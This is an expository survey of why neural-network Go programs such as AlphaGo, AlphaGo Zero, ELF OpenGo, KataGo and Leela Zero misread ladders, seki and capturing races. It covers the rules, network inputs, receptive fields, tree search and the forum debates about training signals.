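# Ladders, seki and capturing races as blind spots of neural-network Go programs

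## The three motifs and how a Go network judges a position

Go is a board game in which two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on a grid, each trying to control more of it than the other. It began in China more than 2,500 years ago, and over 46 million people know how to play it, most of them in East Asia. Computers played it badly for decades, until 2016, when AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that combined neural networks with a search through possible moves, beat the top professional Lee Sedol four games to one. Its successors are stronger than any human player.

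The same kind of program has also made mistakes that an intermediate club player would avoid. Most occur in ladders (long zigzag chases), seki (standoffs in which neither side can attack without losing its own stones) and capturing races between large groups. These mistakes are odd because a person can usually settle such a position by following a line across the board or by counting.

### The rules

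The board has 19 vertical and 19 horizontal lines, and stones go on the 361 points where the lines cross. A point's name combines a letter for the column (A to T from the left, skipping I) and a number for the row (1 to 19 from the bottom), so D4 is near the lower left corner and Q16 is near the upper right. Black moves first. Stones stay where they are until the opponent captures them.

A stone's liberties are the empty points next to it along the lines of the board, not diagonally. A lone stone has four liberties in the middle of the board, three on the edge and two in the corner. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group and share their liberties. When a player fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A group with one liberty left is in atari, which means the opponent can capture it on the next move. Most rule sets forbid a move that leaves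 the player's own stones without a liberty, unless it captures something. All rule sets forbid a move that immediately restores the previous position.

An eye is an empty space that a group encloses. For example, black stones on B1, D1, A2, B2, C2 and D2 form one group with two eyes, A1 and C1. White can surround this group completely but never capture it, because a white stone played in either eye would have no liberties while Black's group still had the other eye as a liberty. Two separate eyes make a group permanently safe. A surrounded group with one eye or none normally dies.

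The game ends when both players pass. Under area scoring, which these programs use, each player gets one point for every intersection their stones occupy or surround, and White gets a bonus called komi, typically 7.5 points, for moving second. An empty intersection that borders both colours counts for neither player. If a group of 30 stones dies, its owner loses 30 points and the opponent gains 30, a swing of 60 points. Strong players often win by only two or three.

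### Ladders

Put a white stone on C4 and black stones on B4, C3 and D3. Black plays C5, and White's stone is in atari with D4 as its only liberty. White extends to D4 (move 2), which gives the group two liberties, D5 and E4. Black takes E4 (3), so White has to extend to D5 (4). Black takes D6 (5), White extends to E5 (6), Black takes F5 (7), White E6 (8), Black E7 (9), White F6 (10). Here is the lower left of the board at that point, with X for Black and O for White:

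```
8  . . . . . . . .
7  . . . . X . . .
6  . . . X O O . .
5  . . X O O X . .
4  . X O O X . . .
3  . . X X . . . .
2  . . . . . . . .
   A B C D E F G H
```

This is a ladder. Every black move gives atari, and White has only one way to extend each time. Black can give atari in two ways at each turn, but only one of them keeps White to two liberties after the next extension.

The white stones at D4 and E5 are moves 2 and 6, so each step along the diagonal takes four moves, two by each player. The twelve steps from D4 to Q16 take 48 moves. On an otherwise empty board, the chase continues into the corner. White reaches S18 at move 58, Black plays T18, White plays S19, and Black fills the last liberty at T19 with move 61, capturing 31 stones.

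If White also has a stone on Q16 before the chase starts, the first 46 moves are the same. Black then gives atari at Q15, White extends to P16, and the fleeing group connects to the stone on Q16. The group now has three liberties (P17, Q17 and R16), so Black can no longer give atari. The stone on Q16 is called a ladder breaker. Black is much worse off than before the chase, because the black stones along its path are weak. White can play F4, for instance, and put E4 and F5 in atari at once. Whether Black's move at C5 wins 31 stones or wrecks Black's position therefore depends on one stone twelve steps away.

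A player can judge this ladder without imagining all 48 moves. The starting position above comes from *What's it like reading out a ladder?* (Hyperpape, 2016), a question posted on a Go forum. A 5-dan amateur answered that a few moves are enough to show the two diagonal lines along which the ladder will run. If an enemy stone lies between those lines, or touches one of them from outside, the ladder fails. In the position above, away from the ladder's start and the edges of the board, a lone white stone breaks the ladder if it is on one of the four diagonals that the ladder's own stones will occupy or on the next diagonal on either side, but not if it is one diagonal further out.

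Another reply in the thread describes a second shortcut: sliding the distant stones back along the diagonal until they are next to the start, then reading the short ladder instead. This helps when the far end holds stones of both colours. With a white stone on O13 and a black one on P13, White escapes. If the same pair is one line higher, on O14 and P14, Black captures, although a white stone stands in the ladder's path in both cases. Black captures because the second pair, slid back ten steps, lands on D4 and E4, where moves 2 and 3 of an ordinary ladder go.

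People do misread ladders, although one that runs across an empty board is elementary. Hyperpape, a reasonably strong amateur, could picture the stones only up to the eighth or ninth move and often had to start again at a bend. Others in the thread warned that the diagonals are reliable only while the path is clear, since a ladder can change direction when it hits other stones, and one added that even professionals occasionally misread a ladder. The Go server Pandanet teaches beginners to look ahead step by step in such cases, which players call "reading".

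### Seki

A seki needs two groups, neither with two eyes, that share their last liberties. This one sits on the lower edge:

```
4  . X X X O O
3  . X O O X O
2  . X O . X O
1  . X O . X O
   A B C D E F
```

Black surrounds White's four stones on C1, C2, C3 and D3, and White surrounds Black's three stones on E1, E2 and E3. In this example, the surrounding stones belong to larger groups that are safe. The two enclosed groups share their only two liberties, D1 and D2.

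If White plays D1 to try to capture Black, White's group has only one liberty left, D2, and Black plays there to capture five stones. If White plays D2 instead, Black captures by playing D1. Black also loses stones by moving first, since White can answer Black D1 at D2 and capture four. Both players therefore leave the position alone until the end of the game, and both groups live without two eyes. Under area scoring, White then has four points here and Black has three, with D1 and D2 counting for neither. The rules allow White to move into the standoff, but doing so gives Black all nine points, a swing of ten.

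In *Seki with 2 Liberties per Chain in the game of Go* (2016), the mathematician Thomas Wolf defines seki by two conditions. Either side could capture all the other's stones if it were allowed to move repeatedly, but when the players alternate, neither can capture anything important without losing more than it gains. The importance of the stones can therefore decide whether a position is seki. In one of Wolf's examples, shrinking a black group from three stones to one destroys the seki, so two positions can have the same pattern of shared liberties but opposite outcomes.

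Players recognise simple forms of seki at sight. In *Revisiting Coexistence by Seki (雙活) in the Game of Go (圍棋)*, Müller (2024) compares a person with his group's program for solving Go exactly on small boards. The program had to search six moves ahead and evaluate 438 positions to establish that a position on a four-by-four board was a seki, while a person, he writes, needs one look. The comparison shows how much work recognition saves, but it doesn't indicate which positions are hard for a neural network, because the program proves its results by search. Seki is harder to recognise when the groups have an eye each or when it has not yet formed. Müller shows a black area that looks safe, and that many programs also judge safe, in which White can still make a seki.

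### Capturing races

In a capturing race, two adjacent groups without two eyes are cut off from help, and each can survive only by capturing the other. Take this position:

```
6  . O O O X X X
5  . O . X O X X
4  . O . X O . X
3  . O . X O . X
2  . O . X O . X
1  . O . X O . X
   A B C D E F G
```

Black's group occupies D1 to D5, and White's occupies E1 to E5. The outer stones are again safe. Black has five liberties, C1 to C5, and White has four, F1 to F4. *Counting Liberties in Go Capturing Races* calls these plain liberties, meaning that the opponent can fill each of them without a preparatory move.

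If White starts, White fills C1, Black F1, White C2, Black F2, White C3 and Black F3. White then plays C4, which puts Black in atari, but Black fills F4 and captures all five white stones. If Black starts, Black wins with one more move to spare. Black's five liberties beat White's four whoever moves first, so a strong player plays no further move there. With an extra white stone on C5, each side has four liberties and the side to move wins. To win, the side moving first needs at least as many liberties as its opponent, and the side moving second needs at least one more.

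Shared liberties complicate the count, since filling one takes a liberty from both groups. *Semeai 101* (antti, 2021), by a teacher at the Nordic Go Dojo, advises filling the outside liberties first. It counts the attacker's outside liberties plus one shared liberty against all of the defender's liberties. In its example, White has seven liberties and Black five, including three shared. White's attack therefore counts as five (four outside and one shared) against Black's five, so White captures if it moves first. If Black moves first, only two shared liberties remain at the end, which is the seki in the previous diagram. Segoe's *A Rule For Seki*, in an older British Go journal, covers a race with six outside liberties against five, plus two shared. The same method gives seven against seven, so the result is again capture or seki depending on who moves first.

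antti calls a capturing race in which only one group has an eye "monstrously unfair", because that group benefits from every shared liberty and the other group benefits from none.

For a person, then, the number of stones hardly matters. A forty-stone group with six liberties takes a little longer to trace than a five-stone group with six liberties, but the rule for who wins is the same.

### From the board to a move

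The programs that misjudge these positions do not contain such rules unless a programmer adds them. Their basic design goes back to AlphaGo and its successors AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. Two open reimplementations document this design well. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes Facebook's program of the same name, and *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) describes David Wu's KataGo.

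The network receives the board as a stack of 19-by-19 tables, called planes. One plane has a 1 wherever the player to move has a stone and a 0 elsewhere, and another does the same for the opponent. Other planes can hold anything that ordinary code can compute for each point, such as how many liberties the group there has. A fact supplied this way is called an input feature.

The network then applies 3x3 convolutions. Each convolution multiplies the numbers on a point and its eight neighbours by weights learned in training, adds them up and writes the result on that point of a new plane. The weights are the same everywhere on the board, so whatever the network learns about a shape in one corner applies in the others. Each layer repeats this with different sets of weights, producing 256 planes in the largest networks of ELF OpenGo and of KataGo's first main run. Two such layers, with their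 input added to their output, form a residual block, and both of these networks have twenty blocks.

After one convolution, the number at D4 depends on the 3x3 square around D4. After two it depends on a 5x5 square, and after n on a square 2n + 1 points wide. This square is called the receptive field of D4. A stone on Q16 needs at least twelve layers, or six residual blocks, to have any effect at D4. Twenty blocks contain forty layers, so the receptive field of every point covers the whole board. Information can therefore reach any point from any other, but the weights must also preserve it through each layer and combine it correctly with information from the points in between. The network must likewise count the liberties of a group that winds across the board by combining small neighbourhoods layer by layer. Wu considered the limited radius of convolutions enough of a handicap that he added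 global pooling to KataGo. At several places in the network, the mean and maximum of each plane over the entire board feed back into every point.

The network has two main outputs. The policy is a list of probabilities for the next move, and the value is an estimate of the chance of winning. KataGo has further outputs, including an ownership prediction, which estimates who will own each point at the end of the game. Wu added it because a lost game doesn't show where the network went wrong, whereas an error in ownership can be traced to a particular region.

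Policy alone already plays well. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, put a strong KataGo network without any search on a par with a top-100 European player. The rest of the strength comes from tree search. Starting from the current position, the program descends through a tree of possible continuations until it reaches a position it has not yet evaluated, runs the network on it, adds it to the tree, and updates the averages along the way. One such descent is a visit. At each position on the way down, the program follows the move c with the highest score under a rule called PUCT:

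PUCT(c) = V(c) + k · P(c) · √N / (1 + N(c))

V(c) is the average value found so far below move c, P(c) is the policy's probability for c, N(c) is the number of visits to c, and N is the total number of visits to all moves from this position. The constant k is 1.1 in KataGo. The formula favors moves that have turned out well so far, and adds a bonus that is higher for moves with a high policy probability and shrinks as a move collects visits. When the search ends, the program normally plays the move with the most visits.

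Search can correct the network's errors, but the policy guides which moves are explored. KataGo provisionally scores an untried move up to 0.2 below the position's average. Suppose the policy gives one move nearly all the probability and the right move one chance in a thousand. With Wu's constants, and if the favoured move keeps scoring as well as the position's average, it takes about 35,000 visits for the exploration bonus to overcome that deficit and for the search to try the right move for the first time. ELF OpenGo normally used 1,600 visits per move.

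Reading a long sequence also takes many visits. When all values are equal, visits divide roughly in proportion to the policy. If each correct move of a 48-move ladder receives 90 percent of the visits that reach its position, about ten of 1,600 visits reach the end. At 80 percent, practically none do.

The weights come from self-play. As Tian and colleagues describe the AlphaGo Zero procedure, the current network plays games against itself, using search for every move, and stores each position together with the search's distribution of visits (π) and the game's result (z). Training then adjusts the weights θ to reduce

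(V − z)² − Σ π · log p + c‖θ‖²

where V and p are the network's value and policy. The first term pushes the value towards the actual result. The second pushes the policy towards the moves that the search preferred, and the third keeps the weights small. In AlphaGo Zero a new network replaced the old one if it won at least 55 percent of 400 test games; AlphaZero dropped the test. The better network guides a better search, which produces better games to learn from. ELF OpenGo went through about 20 million games in this way.

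A zero-style program is one trained this way from random play, given the rules but no human games or hand-coded Go concepts such as the ladder. It can learn only from positions that its own games and searches produce, so during training it adds random noise to the policy at the start of each search to try moves it would otherwise ignore.

An early ELF OpenGo network won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. Its estimate of its winning chances sometimes fell abruptly during those games, which Tian and colleagues read as a sign of weaknesses, including ladders, but the professionals could not keep the advantage they gained. The team's later, stronger network never fully mastered ladders either. Wang and colleagues trained an opponent that won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo running at superhuman search settings, chiefly by capturing large ring-shaped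 groups, yet lost to human amateurs. Much of the research on these programs since 2014 has been about why a program that beats champions can fail to follow a ladder or count five liberties, and whether the remedy lies in the inputs, the training games, the search or the network itself.

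## Before 2017: programs are given ladders and liberties by hand

Go programs could read ladders long before they could play well. According to *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go* (Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud, 2013), early programs were rule-based systems that handled basic tactics such as ladders, and programs before about 2006 typically included a ladder-reading module. Yet as late as 2000, no program had won with a nine-stone head start, the highest handicap in regular use, in the yearly matches against young players, often trainee professionals.

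### Ladder routines

A ladder is easy for ordinary code because each side has so few sensible moves. Fuego, an open-source program from the University of Alberta, is a good example. In *GoLadder.cpp*, the file that contains its ladder routine, the attacker is the "hunter" and the chased group is the "prey". The routine plays out the chase on the program's own board, then takes the moves back. It follows a few rules:

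- A prey with three or more liberties has escaped.
- If the prey has one liberty and the hunter is to move, the hunter captures it.
- If the prey has two liberties and the hunter is to move, the hunter fills one of them. When one of these points has three empty neighbours and is not next to the other, the routine tries only that point, because the prey would otherwise play there and get three liberties. In other cases it tries one point and, if that fails, the second.
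- If the prey has one liberty and is to move, it tries to capture any neighbouring hunter stones that are in atari, and otherwise extends.

In the ladder from the previous section, White's extension to D4 leaves liberties at D5 and E4. E4 has three empty neighbours and D5 only two, so the routine considers only E4 for Black. White has nothing to capture and must extend to D5. Now the liberties are D6 and E5, and only D6 has three empty neighbours. The pattern repeats until the chase reaches the edge, so the routine settles the whole 61-move ladder after looking at roughly 60 positions. Searching every legal move would produce more than 120,000 continuations after two moves. The routine needs no special treatment for ladder breakers. With a white stone on Q16, the fleeing group has three liberties once it reaches P16, and the routine returns "escaped".

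Fuego runs the routine twice, once with each side moving first, to find out whether the group is captured, safe or dependent on whose turn it is. The answer is exact only for ladders in this narrow sense. According to a comment in the code, the routine can miss an escape that starts with a preparatory move elsewhere. Ladders can also branch, and Couëtoux and his co-authors cite a proof by Crasmaru and Tromp that ladders in general are PSPACE-complete, a class of problems with no known fast method. Positions like those in such proofs rarely arise in ordinary games.

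GNU Go, another open-source program, read ladders as part of a more general search for captures. GNU Go's *Tactical reading* explains that the search considers a range of attacks and defences for the first 16 moves. After that, it treats any group that gets three liberties as alive, which is enough to follow a ladder to the end. In *a reading test* (October 2003), Farneback changed the rule for when to give up on a deep ladder, because the program had failed on a position from a real game.

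Capturing races needed more code. The search examined one group at a time, so it could classify two neighbouring groups with three or four liberties each as both dead. A separate function looked for such pairs and corrected their classification, and GNU Go had another module for races between larger groups.

### Random playouts

From 2006 the strongest programs evaluated a position by playing random moves to the end of the game thousands of times and using the share of wins as the position's value. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), earlier experiments with random playouts had produced reasonable but not great moves, and the breakthrough came when programmers added a tree search. By the end of 2013 the best programs were only about four handicap stones weaker than top professionals on the full board.

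Playouts evaluate seki poorly. In the example from the previous section, good players leave the two groups' shared liberties, D1 and D2, empty. Simple playouts forbid little more than filling one's own eyes, so they allow moves at D1 and D2, which are not eyes. As the rest of the board fills up, one side plays on one of them, and one of the groups is captured. The playout then typically gives all nine points to one side.

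More playouts don't fix this. Suppose White wins the game if the seki holds, but wins only half of the playouts. The estimate should be 100 percent, but it will usually be within about three percentage points of 50 percent after 1,000 playouts, and within about 0.3 after 128,000. Moves inside the search tree improve as the search goes on, so the tree could correct the blunder at D1 if it came early enough. But the blunder may come at any time in the rest of the game, usually long after the tree has ended and the random moves have begun.

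In capturing races, random players fill the wrong liberties, including their own. In the earlier race, Black has five liberties and White has four. If the nine liberties are filled in random order, White runs out first whenever the last liberty left is Black's. That happens five times in nine, so random play gives Black a 56 percent chance of winning a race that Black cannot lose with correct play.

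Couëtoux and colleagues compare two larger races. In one, both sides have eight liberties and White must fill one immediately. In the other, Black leads by eight liberties to six and would waste a move by playing there. No program of the time could reliably tell the two apart. The same rough calculation suggests that this is because White's urgent move in the first race raises White's share of the random outcomes only from 50 to 53 percent, even though it decides who wins. Tree search helps little because White can fill eight liberties in 40,320 orders. The search spends its time comparing equivalent orders and never gets deep enough to see the capture.

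RAVE, a shortcut used by most strong programs, made matters worse. It judges a move partly by every playout in which the same player makes that move at any later time. Couëtoux and his co-authors show a position in which White's only winning move is B2, which prevents a seki. Fuego missed it because in many playouts another liberty, A5, had already been filled. B2 is a blunder after that, so its average was very low.

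The best measurements of these errors come from Huang and Müller, in *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods in Computer Go*. They tested ten leading programs from 2012 and 2013 on 33 seki positions on a nine-by-nine board. In each position, White was to move and could win by playing the right move, which was sometimes a pass. The playout programs used 1,000 to 128,000 playouts per move.

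Zen and Steenvreter solved all 33 positions at their best settings, The Many Faces of Go 32 and Crazy Stone 30. All four contained a lot of hand-written Go knowledge. Fuego, whose playouts had no knowledge of seki, failed in about half the positions. GNU Go, a weaker program overall, solved 29. Extra playouts made little difference except for Aya, which improved from 27 to 32. Huang and Müller had designed the positions so that playouts would decide them, so Fuego's failure rate doesn't show how often it went wrong in real games. But the comparison supports their conclusion that the programs needed seki knowledge in the playouts.

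A second set of 15 positions tested programs on two simultaneous fights. White has two groups that a competent player would keep alive but that often die in playouts. If each group survives in 60 percent of playouts, both survive in only 36 percent. Black is lost in every position, and in the strictest version of the test a program passed a position if it put Black's chances of winning at 30 percent or less. Fuego passed none of the 15, even with 128,000 playouts, and another program, Gomorra, passed one. Most programs did much better when the testers made one of the groups solid, because the tree search could then often settle the remaining fight.

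The test was based on a problem seen in actual play. In a 2010 game in Barcelona, a Fuego prototype estimated its chances at close to 50 percent for thirty moves after its professional opponent considered the game over. Huang and Müller left a test set for capturing races to future work, so the evidence on races from this period is mostly examples.

### The first deep networks

In 2014 two groups trained deep convolutional networks to predict the moves of strong human players, and both gave their networks hand-coded information about liberties. Clark and Storkey (2014), in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, used six input planes for the stones, three for each player, to mark groups with one, two, and three or more liberties. Ordinary code counted each group's liberties and marked every stone in the group accordingly, so the network did not have to trace the group itself,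 but the network received no input about ladders.

In a smaller test network, leaving out the liberty counts lowered the share of correctly predicted moves from 36.77 to 35.65 percent. The loss is modest, but few moves in a game depend on an exact liberty count. The counts also did not distinguish five liberties from four, so a race of five against four, which is already decided, looked the same as four against four, where the next move decides the outcome.

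*Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) describes a network with 36 input planes. Four showed whether a group had one, two, three, or at least four liberties. Another six showed how many liberties would result from a move at each point, and seven showed how many stones the move would capture. One plane marked the points where a move would capture stones in a ladder, as worked out by a conventional search.

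This network predicted 55 percent of the moves and, without any search, beat GNU Go in 97 percent of games. Maddison and colleagues found that the ladder plane helped slightly and thought their results would be much the same without it, but they meant overall results and didn't test ladder positions separately. They also noticed that the network sometimes played as if it had misjudged whether large groups were alive or dead, and suggested Monte Carlo search as a remedy.

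Facebook's Darkforest, described in *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (Tian and Zhu, 2015), had no ladder plane. Its smaller set of 25 planes again divided groups into those with one, two, and three or more liberties, and left out anything that required simulating a move. The strongest version without search reached 3 dan on the Go server KGS, the level of a good amateur.

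Darkforest made some basic errors in its games on the server. It sometimes failed to save a large connected group in a capturing race or to make two eyes, and it lost a few games because of ladders. Tian and Zhu believed that the network had not learned the ladder pattern because ladders are rare in real games, and they added a simple search module to handle them. Their explanation is plausible, since strong players seldom play out a ladder they can see will fail, but they did not test it by adding ladders to the training games. They also did not report how many games the program lost in each way.

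Adding a tree search made Darkforest much stronger, but its local tactics remained weak. To save time, the search considered only the network's top three or five moves in each position. If the only move that would save a group was not among them, the search could not find it, however many playouts it ran.

### AlphaGo

AlphaGo, which beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, received more hand-computed information than any of these. Its policy network had 48 input planes, and its separate value network had the same 48 plus one for the colour to play.

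| | Clark and Storkey | Maddison and colleagues | Darkforest | AlphaGo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty counts | 1, 2, 3+ | 1, 2, 3, 4+ | 1, 2, 3+ | 1 to 7, 8+ |
| Liberties after a move | no | yes | no | yes |
| Ladder capture | no | yes | no | yes |
| Ladder escape | no | no | no | yes |
| Total planes | 8 | 36 | 25 | 48 |

The planes that bear on ladders and capturing races were these:

- **Liberties (8 planes).** For each stone, they show whether its group has one liberty, two, and so on up to eight or more. The network could therefore tell five liberties from four, but not nine from twelve.
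- **Liberties after move (8 planes).** For each possible move, they show how many liberties there will be once the stone is on the board. A move that leaves the player's own group in atari stands out immediately.
- **Capture size and self-atari size (8 planes each).** The first group shows how many enemy stones a move would capture, and the second how many of the player's own stones it would expose to capture.
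- **Ladder capture (1 plane).** It has a 1 wherever a move would successfully capture stones in a ladder.
- **Ladder escape (1 plane).** It has a 1 wherever a move would successfully get stones out of a ladder.

In the ladder from the previous section, the capture plane has a 1 at C5 when the path is clear and a 0 when White has a stone on Q16. Once Black has played C5, the escape plane has a 1 at D4 only if there is a ladder breaker.

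These two planes could also supply information that the policy network could not otherwise reach. The network had one layer of 5x5 convolutions and eleven of 3x3, so a stone could affect its score for a move at most 13 lines away. Q16 is 13 columns from C5, just within that range. A white stone on R17 would break the ladder too, but it is one column too far. The ladder search had no such limit, and it put its result on the point where the player had to decide.

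DeepMind also trained policy networks with fewer planes. A network with 12, covering the stones and how recently each had been played, predicted 54.7 percent of human moves and won 30 percent of its games against AlphaGo's own policy network, with neither side using search. Adding the eight liberty planes left the accuracy at 54.7 percent but raised the win rate to 38 percent. With all 48 planes, the accuracy was 55.4 percent and the networks were evenly matched. The last step added both ladder planes along with 26 others, so the experiment cannot isolate their effect. But it shows that an input can affect play while barely changing how well a network predicts moves, which is a reason for caution about the small benefit that Maddison and his co-authors had found.

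AlphaGo had no input for seki or for the outcome of a capturing race. It still used playouts, which are fast games played to the end, and averaged their results with the value network's estimate to evaluate a position. The playouts followed learned local patterns and used less hand-written Go knowledge than the best earlier programs. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used neither playouts nor the ladder and liberty planes.

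## 2017 to 2019: AlphaGo Zero and Leela Zero learn without ladder features

AlphaGo Zero's network received 17 input planes, where AlphaGo's policy network had received 48. Eight of the 17 show the stones of the player to move, in the current position and the seven before it, and another eight do the same for the opponent's stones. The last plane gives the colour to play. The network needs the earlier positions because Go forbids repetition, and the colour because White gets komi.

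*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) lists the knowledge of Go that AlphaGo Zero still used. The program had the rules and a scoring method, its input matched the grid of the board, and its training used the fact that the rules stay the same when a position is rotated or reflected or its colours are swapped. It used no other knowledge of Go, and it dropped even the ban on filling one's own eyes that all earlier programs had used.

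DeepMind was testing a general method. In the announcement, *AlphaGo Zero* (2017), Silver and Hassabis explain that human knowledge is too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable for some problems, so they wanted algorithms that could do without it. Ladder planes, however useful, would have undermined the test by building human knowledge of Go into the program.

The first version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days on 4.9 million games and won 100–0 against the program that had defeated Lee Sedol. A 40-block version trained for 40 days on 29 million games and beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master used the same learning method and network design, but it kept AlphaGo's hand-coded inputs and playouts and started from human games. A program therefore didn't need ladder features to become the strongest in the world. The match against Master doesn't measure how much those features helped, because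 the two programs differed in several ways.

Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero discovered life and death, capturing races and much else from the rules alone. Surprisingly, it learned ladders only "much later in training", although they are among the first things people learn. The paper gives ladders one sentence, with no test and no date, though it dates the first appearance of several standard corner sequences, so it is unclear how late or how reliably the program learned them. The paper does not list seki among the program's discoveries.

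### Why ladders came late

Go programmers on the computer-go mailing list discussed the remark in October 2017. In a thread also called *AlphaGo Zero* (2017), Brian Sheppard wondered whether the network's representation of the board was to blame. He wrote that convolutions suit Go because stones mostly affect nearby stones and a good shape in one place is usually good in another. A ladder, however, can depend on a distant stone.

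Sheppard suggested collecting positions that the program had badly misevaluated and searching them for new input features. He expected this to find something like "ladder breaker", though not "liberty count".

A reply in the *AlphaGo Zero* thread suggested instead that understanding ladders may not be worth much if the opponent doesn't understand them either, since every decisive ladder is then practically a coin toss. The reply added that ladders are hard to learn in small steps. A program can learn life and death by starting with simple cases and moving on to harder ones, but a ladder requires features that build up through many layers before any of it works.

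A network can learn short ladders first, but a convolutional network can't simply extend what it has learned to longer ones. Each layer has its own weights, so if a few layers have learned to follow a ladder for three steps, the layers after them still have to learn the next three separately.

The best evidence came in January 2018 from David Wu, who later wrote KataGo and posts as "lightvector". In *Leela Zero Stuck*, a thread on the Go forum Life In 19x19, he described training networks on professional games. When he trained a network to mark all stones in inescapable atari, instead of predicting the professional's next move, it learned to solve long ladders at distances close to the limit of its receptive field.

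So convolutions can follow a ladder if the training target depends on it directly. Wu's result makes the training signal a more likely cause of the difficulty with ladders, but it doesn't entirely rule out the board representation, because his networks also had liberty counts as inputs and AlphaGo Zero's did not.

Sheppard also mentioned the idea that ladders matter less than people suppose. He attributed it to the paper, which only describes it as surprising that ladders were learned so late. The idea has some merit when both players misread ladders equally often, because their mistakes roughly cancel out. But against an opponent who can read ladders, a single one can decide the game, as the public copies of AlphaGo Zero soon showed.

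### Leela Zero's ladder errors

DeepMind did not release AlphaGo Zero's network. Gian-Carlo Pascutto, a programmer who had taken part in the mailing-list thread, started Leela Zero to repeat the experiment in public. According to the project's documentation, recomputing the weights would take about 1,700 years on ordinary hardware, so volunteers ran self-play games on their own computers and uploaded the games.

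By early January 2018 Leela Zero was playing at about 4 dan on one Go server, with a network of only five residual blocks. In *Leela Zero Stuck*, one volunteer posted a game between two Leela Zero networks as evidence that the networks could use ladder breakers over long distances. A player facing a working ladder can sometimes place a stone in its path that both breaks the ladder and threatens something else, and the opponent can't answer both threats. But a 5-dan player pointed out that the stone in this game did not break the ladder.

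Uberdude, a British 4-dan, thought the networks had learned what such moves look like (a stone placed against an enemy stone on the ladder's diagonal) without working out whether they succeed. Another player, moha, suspected that the network's limited range was the cause. The ladder ran for only about eight spaces, which was within that range, but the consequences of breaking it probably extended further.

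The forum then calculated that five blocks and the layer before them let a stone affect features up to eleven lines away, one short of the distance from D4 to Q16. Pascutto rejected the stronger claim that the network could use information from only five points away. He explained that its later layers could combine information from opposite ends of the board in the middle, and that the final layer of each output covered the whole board. Wu doubted that this final layer helped much with ladders, because the policy output's final layer received only two planes.

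Limited range handicapped a five-block network, but it can't be the whole explanation, because AlphaGo Zero's smaller network had twenty blocks, more than enough for information to cross the board. Leela Zero had similar trouble with liberties. A comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* links to positions in which it missed that a large group was in atari.

A few days later, Uberdude posted a game in which Leela Zero, playing against a human, got into trouble with a ladder. In July, a user called chut wrote that a common corner opening was enough to lead Leela Zero into a ladder.

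*Spatial Average Pooling for Computer Go* (Cazenave, 2018) describes playing ladders that don't work as a weakness of Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and other zero-style programs. It reports that ELF OpenGo had beaten Leela Zero 200–0, yet sometimes lost games this way. None of these reports gives an error rate, and players are more likely to post a spectacular blunder than a ladder read correctly. Systematic testing began with the ELF team's 100 ladder positions, which *Elf OpenGo paper released* brought to the forum's attention.

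### Two players with the same blind spot

moha found the game against the human surprising. Self-play should have taught the network that it couldn't judge long ladders, so that it would avoid them. Bill Spight, in the exchange with moha and Uberdude in *Leela Zero Stuck*, suggested "mutual blindness" as the explanation. If two players share a blind spot, they have difficulty learning from each other to overcome it. Spight added that this had nothing to do with AI in particular, since people have the same problem.

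Suppose the same network plays both sides of a game, and White starts a ladder that a distant black stone breaks. If the network doesn't account for the distant stone, Black abandons the stone in atari and plays elsewhere, and White later captures it as if the ladder had worked. Black has missed the chance to punish White for starting a bad ladder. The moves are the same with or without the ladder breaker, so training on this game can't teach the network the difference.

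The coin-toss argument from the mailing list describes a different case, in which the players do play the ladder out. The result then depends on the distant stone, so the game contains the information the network needs. But this information is hard to extract, because training has to connect a win or loss with one stone on the far side of the board, possibly a hundred moves or more before the end, while everything else in the game also affects the result.

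moha objected that the side that is behind has a reason to try an unread ladder, because it adds randomness to a losing game. Spight asked how often the next step would actually occur. The noise in self-play can produce one such move, but that is not enough to expose a broken ladder. The chased side has to run and then keep running.

Another participant, kwhyte, predicted that the network would first learn to treat all unclear ladders as working. He argued that running from a long ladder that works is a worse mistake than chasing stones in one that eventually fails. His prediction seems to fit some versions of Leela Zero. In 2020 Uberdude recalled that around network 157 it tended to assume that ladders worked. But he remembered ELF assuming the opposite and making mistakes in ladders that did work. Mutual blindness can explain why such errors persist, but apparently not why a network assumes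 that ladders work rather than fail, or the reverse.

In July 2018, MikeKyle asked in *Deep learning and ladder blindness* whether a program that treats ladders as coin tosses should avoid them when ahead and seek them when behind. moha replied that this had been typical of early Leela Zero, and that its preference for ladders had switched back and forth for a time. He suggested that the preference depended on whether a network had seen more ladder wins or losses in training.

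moha also blamed the way the project chose new networks. Leela Zero's list of frequently asked questions explains that the project kept DeepMind's 55 percent threshold for replacing a network, but ended a match once a statistical test was 95 percent confident of the result, often after a few dozen games instead of 400. Games decided by an early ladder finish quickly, so they made up more of the early results. If those results strongly favoured one network, the match ended before the longer games could correct the impression.

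A preference for ladders is not necessarily bad for a program that searches. moha pointed out that if the policy always suggests the ladder, the search can check it and reject it when it fails. This works best when the ladder starts at or near the current position. A ladder that comes up ten moves into a variation gets far fewer visits, so the program may rely on the network's incorrect initial estimate.

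AlphaGo Zero did eventually learn ladders from self-play, but these difficulties explain why the training signal is weak and why a program can become very strong before it gets much better at ladders. In a later part of *Deep learning and ladder blindness*, Mike Novack added that a ladder can matter without appearing on the board, because the threat of one gives a player useful moves along its path. He argued that people first learn to judge existing ladders and only much later learn to use possible ones, while a network starting from zero has to learn both together.

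### What the project changed and what it left alone

Leela Zero has 18 input planes, one more than AlphaGo Zero. The extra plane helps show whose turn it is and carries no information about ladders. AlphaGo Zero used a single plane for this, filled with ones when Black was to move and zeros when White was. Convolutions also treat the area outside the board as zeros, so the edge was easier to detect when Black was to move. Leela Zero removes this imbalance by using a separate plane for each colour.

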